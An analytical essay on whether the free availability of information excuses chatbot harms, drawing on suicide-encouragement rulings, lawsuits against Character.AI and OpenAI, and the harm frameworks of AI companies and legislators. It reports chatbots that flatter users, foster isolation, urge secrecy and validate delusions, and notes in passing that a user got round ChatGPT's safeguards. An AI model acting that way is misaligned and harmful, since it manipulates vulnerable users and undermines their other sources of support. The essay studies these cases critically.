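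All but 3 of the 7,657 chatbot replies analyzed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 percent of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69 percent of the chatbots' replies and 23 percent of the humans'. In conversations about mental health, the chatbots relied more on encouragement.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any useful answer will qualify if giving a reason counts as persuasion, and a long answer has room for more techniques than a short Reddit comment. The audit doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that "the chatbot only gave information" is rarely a full description of a reply, since the reply usually also makes a case for something.

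Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, studied more serious situations. They started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to severe harm, including suicide, psychosis and anorexia. They used these to generate 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and ran each with four models. Another model judged that 37 percent of the rated replies made things worse, 53 percent made them better and 10 percent made no difference.

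The 37 percent figure is better evidence that chatbots mishandle some crises than of how many they mishandle, and it doesn't estimate how often they hurt people. The researchers built the scenarios from cases that had gone badly and gave all four models equal weight, regardless of how many people use each one. They also wrote the users' messages to follow the stages of a worsening illness, so a good reply couldn't make the simulated user better. The judge didn't see the earlier conversation, so it could miss a reply that was harmless by itself but dangerous in context.

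### Who ends up in the logs

None of this research has a comparison group, and people in crisis may seek out chatbots, so harm that follows a conversation may not have been caused by it. For example, if 1 in 100 (an invented rate) of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning would be hospitalized within a month anyway, 12,000 hospital admissions would come shortly after a troubling conversation even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

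Donated logs add another selection bias, since people donate them after something has gone wrong. Conversations that become public through lawsuits have the same bias. It could also hide benefits. A support group for people harmed by chatbots won't hear from someone who was thinking about suicide and called a friend at a chatbot's suggestion.

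## Lawsuits and court rulings on encouragement

American courts had to decide when words make one person responsible for another's death long before anyone sued over a chatbot, and their rulings don't fit the availability defense well. Minnesota's highest court protected encouragement but let prosecutors punish instructions, nearly the reverse of what a company using the defense would want. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld a young woman's conviction over her boyfriend's suicide even though he had researched suicide extensively himself. The chatbot cases are newer, and much of what the public knows about them comes from one side's allegations.

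### Assisting and encouraging in Minnesota

In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man posing online as a suicidal young nurse answered posts on suicide websites from a 32-year-old man in England and a 19-year-old woman in Canada. He won their trust with sympathy, urged both to end their lives and falsely promised to do the same. Both died by suicide. State law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, and the trial judge found that the defendant had advised and encouraged both victims.

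The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the conviction. In its opinion, reprinted in FindLaw's *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel*, the court rejected three arguments that the First Amendment didn't protect his words. It held that he hadn't incited a crime and that his words weren't part of one, because suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada. It also held that his lies weren't fraud, because he gained nothing of value from them.

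The state could still restrict protected speech if its law served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. Preserving life was a compelling interest, so the remaining question was whether the law's three verbs, "assist", "advise" and "encourage", were narrow enough. The court took "assist" to mean giving a particular person what they need to carry out the act, and held that instructions alone can qualify. It upheld the ban on assisting because such help is closely linked to the death. It struck "advise" and "encourage" from the law, since neither required that link. The court read "encourage" as giving someone "courage, confidence, or hope", which could cover a lot of ordinary conversation.

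This precedent is awkward for a company that says it only provided facts. The court treated instructions to one person as the more direct cause of death, and it never asked whether that person could have found them elsewhere. It also drew a fine distinction by defining "advise" as "inform", so informing someone about suicide is protected, but instructing them may not be. A dissenting judge argued that assisting requires something concrete, such as supplying materials, because otherwise a book describing suicide might be illegal. The majority answered that the law covers only speech aimed at a particular individual. A chatbot's reply is written for one person, so in that respect it resembles the man's messages more than a book.

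In one of the two deaths, the instructions may not have mattered, because the young woman already had a plan and didn't adopt the one he pressed on her. If he contributed to her death, it was probably through false companionship and pressure to act soon, both of which the ruling largely protects. *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (2014), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, concluded that the majority was wrong.

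### Words alone in Massachusetts

In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld a conviction for involuntary manslaughter that rested on text messages and phone calls. The defendant was 17. Her boyfriend was 18 and had a history of depression and of suicide attempts that he had abandoned or sought rescue from. At first she urged him to get professional help. Later she helped him plan, played down his fears about how his family would cope, and scolded him for delaying. On the last night he broke off an attempt, and she told him over the phone to continue and didn't call for help.

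The trial judge found that her weeks of pressure were reckless but did not cause the death, because the young man was still acting on his own plan and research. By stopping, he broke what the judge called the "chain of self-causation". The judge found that her instruction then overpowered his will and caused his death. He considered it "of no consequence" that the young man might have tried again another day and perhaps succeeded.

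The case comes close to testing the availability defense with information held constant. The young man already had the facts, so the defense would cover any information she gave him, yet the court upheld her conviction. The judge also rejected the broader argument that he would have died sooner or later anyway, because what mattered was his death that night.

Still, the ruling could help a company defend itself. Under it, weeks of encouragement were reckless but were not the legal cause of death, and the appeals court stressed that she had coerced him and not "merely" encouraged him. By the same reasoning, someone suing over a chatbot might need to point to a decisive moment, since a year of unhealthy conversation might not be enough.

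The Massachusetts court avoided the free speech problem that had defeated Minnesota's prosecutors. The First Amendment doesn't protect words that are an integral part of a crime, and although suicide is not a crime, recklessly causing someone's death is, whether by words or other means. The court said its ruling did not cover general discussions of suicide, or conversations between a terminally ill adult and a doctor, relative or friend.

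The court also cited an 1816 case in which a prisoner urged the man in the next cell to kill himself. The man did so hours before the state was due to execute him, so he would almost certainly have died soon anyway. The jury acquitted the prisoner, but the court still relied on the instructions to that jury, which said that procuring a suicide by advice can be homicide.

### A manual for murder

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar victims' relatives from suing the publisher of a manual for contract killers that someone had used in a triple murder. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, the judges distinguished between teaching in the abstract that violence is justified, which is protected, and preparing people to commit it, which is not.

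According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, the publisher could be liable if it had the specific purpose of assisting and encouraging crime, and the book both gave exhaustive instructions and "explicitly encouraged" readers to use them. The summary adds that it made no difference that the publisher had addressed a mass audience instead of one person. The US Supreme Court then declined to hear the publisher's appeal, as Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reports, and the case settled before a jury could decide it.

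So the fact that anyone could buy the book did not protect the publisher. But the ruling is hard to use against an AI company because it requires a purpose, and nobody seriously thinks OpenAI built ChatGPT to help murderers. People who sue chatbot companies therefore tend to allege carelessness or defective design, which don't require proof that the company wanted anyone to get hurt.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

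In most civil cases about an injury, the plaintiff has to show but-for causation, meaning that the injury probably wouldn't have happened but for what the defendant did. This is the counterfactual again, with a threshold of just over 50 percent. In the invented example of the 10,000 patients, 200 people stopped their medicine after talking to the encouraging chatbot. Suppose it talked nobody out of stopping. The chance that it made the difference for any one of the 200 then depends on the baseline:

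| Baseline | Would have stopped anyway | Chance that the encouraging chatbot made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive chatbot | 50 of 200 | 75% |
| Plain web page | 90 of 200 | 55% |
| Neutral chatbot with the same facts | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Equally encouraging forum | 180 of 200 | 10% |

On these numbers alone, the same patient would win with either of the first two baselines and lose with the others. A real court would also want evidence about the patient herself, such as a log showing that she had decided to keep taking the medicine and changed her mind after the chatbot replied. But lawyers on both sides have good reason to argue about the baseline. In a criminal case, prosecutors have the much harder task of proving causation beyond a reasonable doubt.

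The plaintiff usually also has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company would have expected harm of this general kind, even if it didn't predict this particular death.

The company can reply that someone else's deliberate choice came between its conduct and the death. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act. Courts have traditionally held that a suicide or a crime breaks the causal link between earlier carelessness and the death, but there are exceptions, such as when the act was exactly the danger the defendant should have guarded against. The Massachusetts ruling can be read in similar terms, with the young man's own choices accounting for what happened until his girlfriend overpowered his will, after which she could be held responsible.

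### Two families' suits

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued Google and the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that a chatbot playing a television character had drawn him in until he no longer wanted to live outside its world, and that he died moments after his last exchange with it. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticized design features such as a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

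These allegations are mainly about a relationship, so the availability defense has little bearing on them. Character.AI argued instead that the First Amendment barred every private claim of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*. She also refused to rule out Google's liability for helping Character.AI.

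*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that the judge analyzed the question only briefly, and that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media. The second point is strong, because people have often blamed a song, film or game for a death and have usually lost in court. An AI companion differs from a film in that it responds to an individual child instead of showing everyone the same scenes. But a person who answers a child is also speaking, so this difference may matter more to whether the words caused harm than to whether they are speech.

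The ruling decided less than the headlines suggested, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this suit and several others, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Legal Newsline reports that they released few details. The settlement ended the case without a finding on whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

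The parents of a 16-year-old boy filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT answered their son's questions about suicide methods, which is a claim about information. They also allege that it presented itself as understanding him better than his family did and discouraged him from letting them see how bad things were. These claims about isolation and secrecy could be true even if every fact he received was on the web.

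In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times. The first point is serious, because someone already in danger might well have died without the chatbot. The last is harder to weigh. The number of referrals doesn't answer the allegation about secrecy, because a chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times and also give them reasons not to tell anyone. But quoting only the worst messages doesn't show that the referrals did no good.

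### The Florida State University shooting

The Florida shooting is a harder case, because the information seems to matter more and nobody has pointed to a moment when ChatGPT told the accused man to attack. The widow of one of the men killed sued in May 2026, and Elizabeth Mall, who was injured, sued in July (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that another survivor sued in August. The allegations in the first two suits fall into four groups, and OpenAI has a reply to each.

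| Type of claim | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | ChatGPT identified his weapons, explained how to use them and answered questions about the campus | The answers were factual and public, and a chatbot isn't liable for criminal use of facts |
| Encouragement | It flattered him, acted as a friend and fed his delusions | It did not encourage or promote harmful activity |
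| Failure to act | It never passed the conversations to a human reviewer | OpenAI couldn't have known his plan and had no duty to warn anyone |
| Design | OpenAI chose how agreeable ChatGPT would be and what it would remember | ChatGPT is not a product, so it can't be a defective one |

OpenAI made the arguments about facts and products in a motion to dismiss three of the suits, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument about the duty to warn.

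OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument about information. Mall alleges that without ChatGPT the accused man "would have been unable to carry out" the attack. That is very hard to believe of a student who knew the campus, had access to a relative's guns and could use a search engine. By the widow's own account, the first gun he tried failed to fire even though he was relying on ChatGPT's instructions, and he then used another. ChatGPT had allegedly told him about that gun too, but nothing in the complaint suggests that he couldn't have learned the same thing elsewhere.

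It would be easier to believe a more modest claim, that months of conversation made him more willing to do it. The widow alleges that ChatGPT befriended a lonely man, endorsed his view of himself as sane and rational, and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. If the logs support that last allegation, it would be the most damaging one in the case, and the fact that information about guns is freely available would not rebut it.

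Other parts of the widow's complaint are less persuasive. Her lawyers fault ChatGPT for giving her husband a warm, supportive reply when he said he was struggling with his mental health, but most people would want it to do that. The lawyers also acknowledge that it advised him to see a therapist.

The plaintiffs' better argument is that the court should look at the whole conversation. Asking when a campus building is busy is normal for a student, but not for one who has been discussing school shootings and his own despair for weeks. Orlando Weekly reports that the messages began in March 2024 and ended minutes before the shooting. OpenAI can argue that the information was freely available only by taking the answers one at a time.

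Mall's suit goes furthest in treating how ChatGPT converses as a design choice. It describes sycophancy, personality and memory as features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust, and notes that memory is on by default. This framing is clever because people who sue over a defective design often compare the product with a safer version of it. The comparison is then with a less agreeable ChatGPT, and what a search engine offers matters much less. That is presumably one reason OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product.

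Some of Mall's evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Her lawyers cite OpenAI's admission that it had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that update about a week after the shooting. They also cite its statement, made months later, that human reviewers look at the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. Both help to show what OpenAI can control, but not which version the accused man was using or what the company knew in April 2025.

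The widow considers the danger obvious, and Martin reported her saying it was "only a matter of time before it happened again". OpenAI's reply that it couldn't have known this man's plan doesn't fully answer her, because foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm. But if that kind is "a user commits a crime", the harm would be foreseeable for nearly every general-purpose tool. A court would probably need a narrower test, such as whether a reasonable company would have built a system to detect this pattern of messages.

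The free-speech question also differs from the one in Minnesota because murder is a crime, so a court could in principle find that words were part of the crime. But helping with a crime usually requires knowledge or intent, and it's unclear how anyone would prove either about a chatbot. The widow has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

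*Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that the accused man's criminal trial has been moved from October 2026 to June 2027. The trial will not decide OpenAI's liability, but it may affect the civil suits, because evidence that he planned the attack would help OpenAI argue that his choice was an intervening act.

Florida's attorney general, who opened the criminal investigation, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It was the first such lawsuit by a state.

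### The user's choice

Many people think it is wrong to blame a chatbot for what an adult decided to do. The accused man in Florida asked the questions, chose the day and allegedly fired the gun. Millions of other people had friendly conversations with ChatGPT that year and hurt nobody. Blaming the software can also distract from others who might have prevented the attack, including whoever stored the guns.

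This objection is strong in the Florida case, but weaker when the user is 14 or is losing touch with reality, because the reason to respect people's choices is that they are able to make them. Civil courts in most American states can also divide responsibility, so a jury could find a man mostly to blame for what he did and a company partly to blame for how its product responded.

It also matters what the user would have turned to without the AI, since a hostile forum or nobody at all might have been worse. A court can't observe what would have happened then, but it can hear evidence about the person's friends, therapist and search history, which may favor either side.

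### Would liability make chatbots less helpful?

A company can reduce its legal risk by having its chatbot talk less to people in distress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 such people write to a chatbot that keeps talking to them. It leads 40 to call a friend they wouldn't otherwise have called, and makes 4 worse. Another version gives a helpline number and ends the conversation, which leads 10 to call a friend and makes nobody worse. If calling a friend does as much good as getting worse does harm, the first version is better, with a net benefit of 36 people against 10. But only the 4 who got worse would have reason to sue, so a company worried about lawsuits would choose the second version.

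This seems to me the best argument against broad liability, and the widow's complaint about a supportive reply shows that the worry has some basis. Under the Minnesota court's definition, encouraging someone means giving them courage, confidence or hope, so a rule against encouragement could also cover a chatbot that gives a desperate person the courage to call their mother.

The argument is weaker against narrow liability. A court could hold a company responsible for a chatbot that endorses a wish to die or tells a child to keep that wish secret, without making the company liable for sympathetic conversation. Companies would then have a reason to fix those replies and less reason to end the conversation. But company lawyers might not trust that distinction, because juries decide these cases after someone has died, with the worst messages in front of them. A cautious company might cut off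 the conversation anyway.

### What one case can show

A single chat log can show that a mechanism is possible. If a user wrote that they wanted to tell their parents, the chatbot advised against it, and the user then said they wouldn't, that is decent evidence that the reply influenced them.

But lawsuits have the same selection bias as donated logs, so they can't show how often this happens or whether chatbots do more harm than good overall. Verdicts can't show this either. If a jury found that a chatbot probably caused one death, the company might still be right that the chatbot prevented others. A verdict for the company might only mean that the plaintiff failed to prove what would have happened without the chatbot.

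## How harm-assessment frameworks treat availability

Unlike courts, which assess harm after it happens, companies and legislators have to decide beforehand which AI replies are too dangerous to allow. Many of the documents they use consider whether the same content is already freely available. Availability counts for a lot when the danger is a weapon or a computer attack, and for little or nothing when it is flattery, dependence or isolation. Companies mostly seem to know where this test stops working when they write rules, if not when they write press statements.

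### Marginal risk in six steps

The best-known version of the test comes from a dispute over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics shouldn't hold every misuse of such a model against it. They should count only the misuse it adds to what people could already do with the internet and other existing technology. The paper sets out six steps for an assessor:

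1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond that.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to grade earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who didn't consent, and child sexual abuse material. Many of the studies had skipped steps, and the paper concluded that existing research was not enough to determine how much risk open models added. This criticism was fair, because showing that a model will explain something dangerous proves little if the same explanation is in a library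 book.

The idea of marginal risk spread quickly. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used it in a report on open-weight models, and advised the government to monitor such models instead of restricting them. Researchers also estimate marginal risk through uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the internet alone and another has the internet and a model. The estimate is the difference between the groups' success rates.

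In all seven kinds of misuse, the user already wants to harm or exploit someone else and needs no encouragement. With a companion chatbot, the user may be the one who gets hurt, and may not have wanted any harm when the conversation began.

The six steps allow an assessor to write "the chatbot encourages a lonely person to withdraw from friends" at step 1. But someone who starts with a list of dangerous facts won't write that, and the later steps can't add it. Step 3, which covers existing defenses, is also harder to apply to this harm. A spam filter blocks a phishing email whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a lonely person's main defense is probably a friend who disagrees with them, and the chatbot may be taking that friend's place.

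### Baselines that a rival can't move

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses one difficulty in the availability defense by using a fixed baseline. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "high" level for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

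Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and that three successive models raise this to 6, 10 and 14 percent. Each model adds only 4 points to what came before it, but the third adds 12 points compared with 2021. Comparing models with a fixed date stops a company from excusing its model by pointing to last year's or a competitor's.

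Using a fixed date makes the comparison less realistic. If an open-weight model gives the same help today, refusing to give it may prevent very little, and a comparison with 2021 will overstate what the refusal achieves. The fixed date is better suited to measuring what AI as a whole has added than what one company's refusal would prevent.

Two California bills make exceptions for information available elsewhere. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than the models it covered. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures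 more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Its definition excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots use.

SB 1047 ruled out only very expensive models as alternative sources, so a smaller chatbot could have counted as one. SB 53 rules out any chatbot built on a foundation model, so the defense that "another chatbot would have said it" fails by definition. But SB 1047 had the better test of access, because it referred to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. A document in an obscure archive might satisfy SB 53's wording even though almost nobody would come across it.

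Both exclusions cover only information. Neither says anything about encouragement, and neither bill was meant for one person's conversation with a companion.

### Eight factors and some separate rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies to ordinary conversations as well as catastrophes. Its eight factors for weighing a possible harm are:

- how likely the harm is
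- the counterfactual impact of what Claude does
- how severe and reversible the harm is
- how many people it affects
- whether Claude is the proximate cause, meaning that it does the harm directly and doesn't just help a person who does it
- whether anyone consented, as when users want information that could hurt only themselves
- how responsible Claude is, which is less if someone deceived it
- how vulnerable the people involved are

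The document gives freely available information as an example of its second factor, counterfactual impact. That factor could also cover what a user would have decided without Claude, or whom they would have asked, but most people will probably remember the example rather than the broader meaning. The document assigns no weights, so two careful readers could apply all eight factors to the same request and disagree.

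Availability also has no bearing on what Anthropic calls "liability harms", which fall on the company because Claude did something "rather than some other AI or human agent". If a newspaper reports that Claude told a teenager to run away from home, the story harms Anthropic's reputation even if other chatbots would have given the same advice.

The company is more willing to use counterfactual reasoning to justify its own existence. It considers powerful AI dangerous but argues that if the technology is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the forefront. The older chemist made much the same argument to George about the weapons laboratory.

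The constitution covers how Claude treats people mostly outside the list of eight. It says Claude should not be sycophantic or try to foster excessive engagement or reliance when that isn't in the person's interest. It lists flattery, manipulation and "fostering isolation" among the things people generally recognize as corrosive, and defines manipulation as influencing someone by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. The constitution's honesty standards also rule out "empty validation".

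These rules apply whether or not the same output is available elsewhere. A flattering reply breaks the rule against sycophancy even if every other chatbot would have flattered the user too. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked. By that standard, volunteering "you don't need them" is harder to justify than answering a question about how to block a phone number.

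Anthropic says Claude's behavior might not always match the document, and the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found some in which Claude validated distorted beliefs.

### OpenAI's Model Spec, 2024 to 2026

Of these documents, the first draft of OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) states the availability defense most plainly. It forbids instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, then says the assistant should provide information that has other reasonable uses "or if the information is generally easy to find online." Because of the "or", easily found information seems to be allowed even if nobody can think of a good use for it. In the draft's examples, the assistant confirms that the US government regulates the Ebola virus, but won't explain how to grow a small sample of a pathogen into a larger one.

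Two other rules in the same draft make no such allowance. One says the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and in its example the assistant declines to answer a question about suicide methods and starts to offer help. The information in that example is no harder to find than the government's list of pathogens. The other rule tells the assistant to withhold people's private or sensitive details "even if the information is available somewhere online."

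The privacy rule is the more surprising of the two, because a request for someone's address is purely a request for information, and the defense should be strongest there. Under OpenAI's draft, the assistant would have refused to help the man find his former partner's new address, even though the records were public. A sensible reason is that people are partly protected by the tedium of collecting scattered facts about them, which a chatbot removes.

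The Model Spec's self-harm rule appeared under the heading about information hazards. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary from the time, proposed splitting that heading into one rule for information that enables catastrophes and another for information "enabling or encouraging self-harm". The split also makes sense for availability, because whether a weapon recipe is already public is central to the first rule but is of very little help in assessing encouragement, which the second rule also covers.

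OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the draft, includes another principle that seems relevant, "Don't try to change anyone's mind." Under this principle, the assistant should aim "to inform, not influence". In the example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. That keeps the chatbot from pressuring people, but it does little to protect someone who falsely believes their family is plotting against them. OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem, since it asked readers to comment on how much responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

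OpenAI also gave an example in which the purpose of the request matters more than the information provided. The assistant refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tells a shop owner which methods to watch for, even though much of the content could be the same. If a thief poses as a shop owner, OpenAI regards that as human misuse, not misbehavior by the AI. That position is reasonable for shoplifting, where the chatbot has no part in the thief's motives.

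By October 2025 the document opened with a set of red lines. OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy", but the wording refers to targeted or large-scale use, so it would fit a propaganda campaign better than one unhealthy friendship. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also committed to giving people "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". This commitment treats the ease of getting a fact as a reason to give it, and the company accepts some responsibility for supplying it. The October 2025 version also added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

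That December, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* set out principles for teenage users, calling for extra care with subjects including self-harm, romantic roleplay, disordered eating and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". The last item concerns what a chatbot does for a user, not what the user can find on the web. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user, according to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*.

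Elgan calls the launch an admission that OpenAI knows its adult product is harmful and can switch the harmful features off. OpenAI's ability to switch them off is hard to dispute, since it did so with some of them. But the launch doesn't show that OpenAI knows the adult product is harmful, because society restricts plenty of things for 14-year-olds that most adults handle well, and an adult might reasonably want an affectionate chatbot. Anyone assessing the adult version can still use the teen version as a baseline from the same company.

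OpenAI rewrote the Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a way for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new subsection covers using earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person intends, which should make it harder to judge each answer in isolation.

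According to OpenAI's updated Model Spec, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails when people need it most, but one that privately decides what somebody really wants is being paternalistic. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise that possibility but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes these passages and finds the document close to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

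### Persuasion as a tracked danger

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It rated persuasion risk by comparing models with human persuaders. A model was rated "medium" if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

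In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. By then a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm had to be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

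Persuasion by chatbots fits those criteria poorly because it usually works slowly and on one person at a time. That may be a good reason to leave it out of a framework for catastrophes, but doing so means relying entirely on the Model Spec, which tells a model how to behave but sets no level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The word "additional" makes this a marginal-harm test, but the comparison is based on what people believe and do rather than which facts they can find. The threshold still requires someone to misuse the model and cause very large harm, so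 it would not cover a chatbot that gradually separates one man from his sister.

A 2024 paper from a Google DeepMind team has a distinction that is more useful for such a man. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, Seliem El-Sayed, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the outcome of persuasion from harm in the process. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from how the persuader got them there, if it involved deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to see a dentist:

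| How the chatbot persuades him | He gets a useful checkup | He pays for treatment he doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reasons that he can check | No harm | Outcome harm |
| Invented warnings about his health | Process harm | Both |

The availability defense can apply only to the outcome harms in the right-hand column. If he would have bought the unnecessary treatment anyway, the chatbot caused no additional outcome harm. The chatbot's invented warnings deceived him either way, even if his brother-in-law might have told him the same lies.

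People can disagree about how much process harm matters when the outcome is good. Most people would forgive a lie that got them to a dentist in time. But a company learns how its chatbot persuades people long before it learns what happened to them, and a chatbot that lies to get people to the dentist will presumably lie about other things.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. This is the Act's main ban on manipulation, and it applies only if the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes them to take one they "would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Tappin pointed out that the Act doesn't specify what alternative "otherwise" refers to. But the test concerns the person's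 decision, so a company can't avoid the ban just by showing that the facts were available on a website.

A neighboring ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation omits the phrase about decisions. But it still applies only if the system distorts a person's behavior, and identifying a distortion requires some idea of how the person would otherwise have behaved.

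### Laws about companion chatbots

Laws written specifically for AI companions mostly impose duties that don't depend on whether users could have found the same thing elsewhere. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at regular intervals that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue.

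Both laws require an operator to have the procedure even if every user could have found the chatbot's statements elsewhere, such as in a forum. This makes the laws easy to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a procedure exists without estimating what would otherwise have happened to users.

A company can comply with both laws without doing much good. A chatbot can remind a 15-year-old every three hours that it isn't human and spend the time in between agreeing that nobody else understands her. The laws mainly cover disclosure and crisis response, the parts of a companion's conduct that are easiest to write rules for.

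### A lonely man and his family

Suppose a man of 26 lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. He writes that his mother and sister criticize everything he does and that he plans to permanently block their numbers on Sunday. He asks the chatbot to confirm that this is right. It replies that he deserves people who value him, that he should go through with it, and that it will always be there for him.

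He may be right about his family. Some people are much better off after leaving cruel relatives, and his messages aren't enough to tell whether he is one of them.

An assessor using the marginal-risk framework gets stuck at step 1 because nobody is misusing anything. If the assessor instead treats the message as a request for information, they will find at step 2 that people cut off their families without chatbots and that any phone's help page explains how to block a number. They will then conclude that the marginal risk is zero. This is correct for the information, but the man wasn't asking how to block a number, so the conclusion doesn't help him.

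Claude's constitution gives more to work with. The man's companion might run on another company's model, but the factors can still be applied to it:

| Factor | The man's request |
|---|---|
| Probability | Unknown, since the chatbot has heard one side |
| Counterfactual impact | None from information; unclear for the decision |
| Severity | He can unblock a number, but the rift may last |
| Breadth | One family, though many users send similar messages |
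| Proximate cause | He makes the decision himself |
| Consent | He asked for this, but his mother and sister didn't |
| Responsibility | Reduced if he has misled the chatbot |
| Vulnerability | High, because he is lonely and relies on the chatbot |

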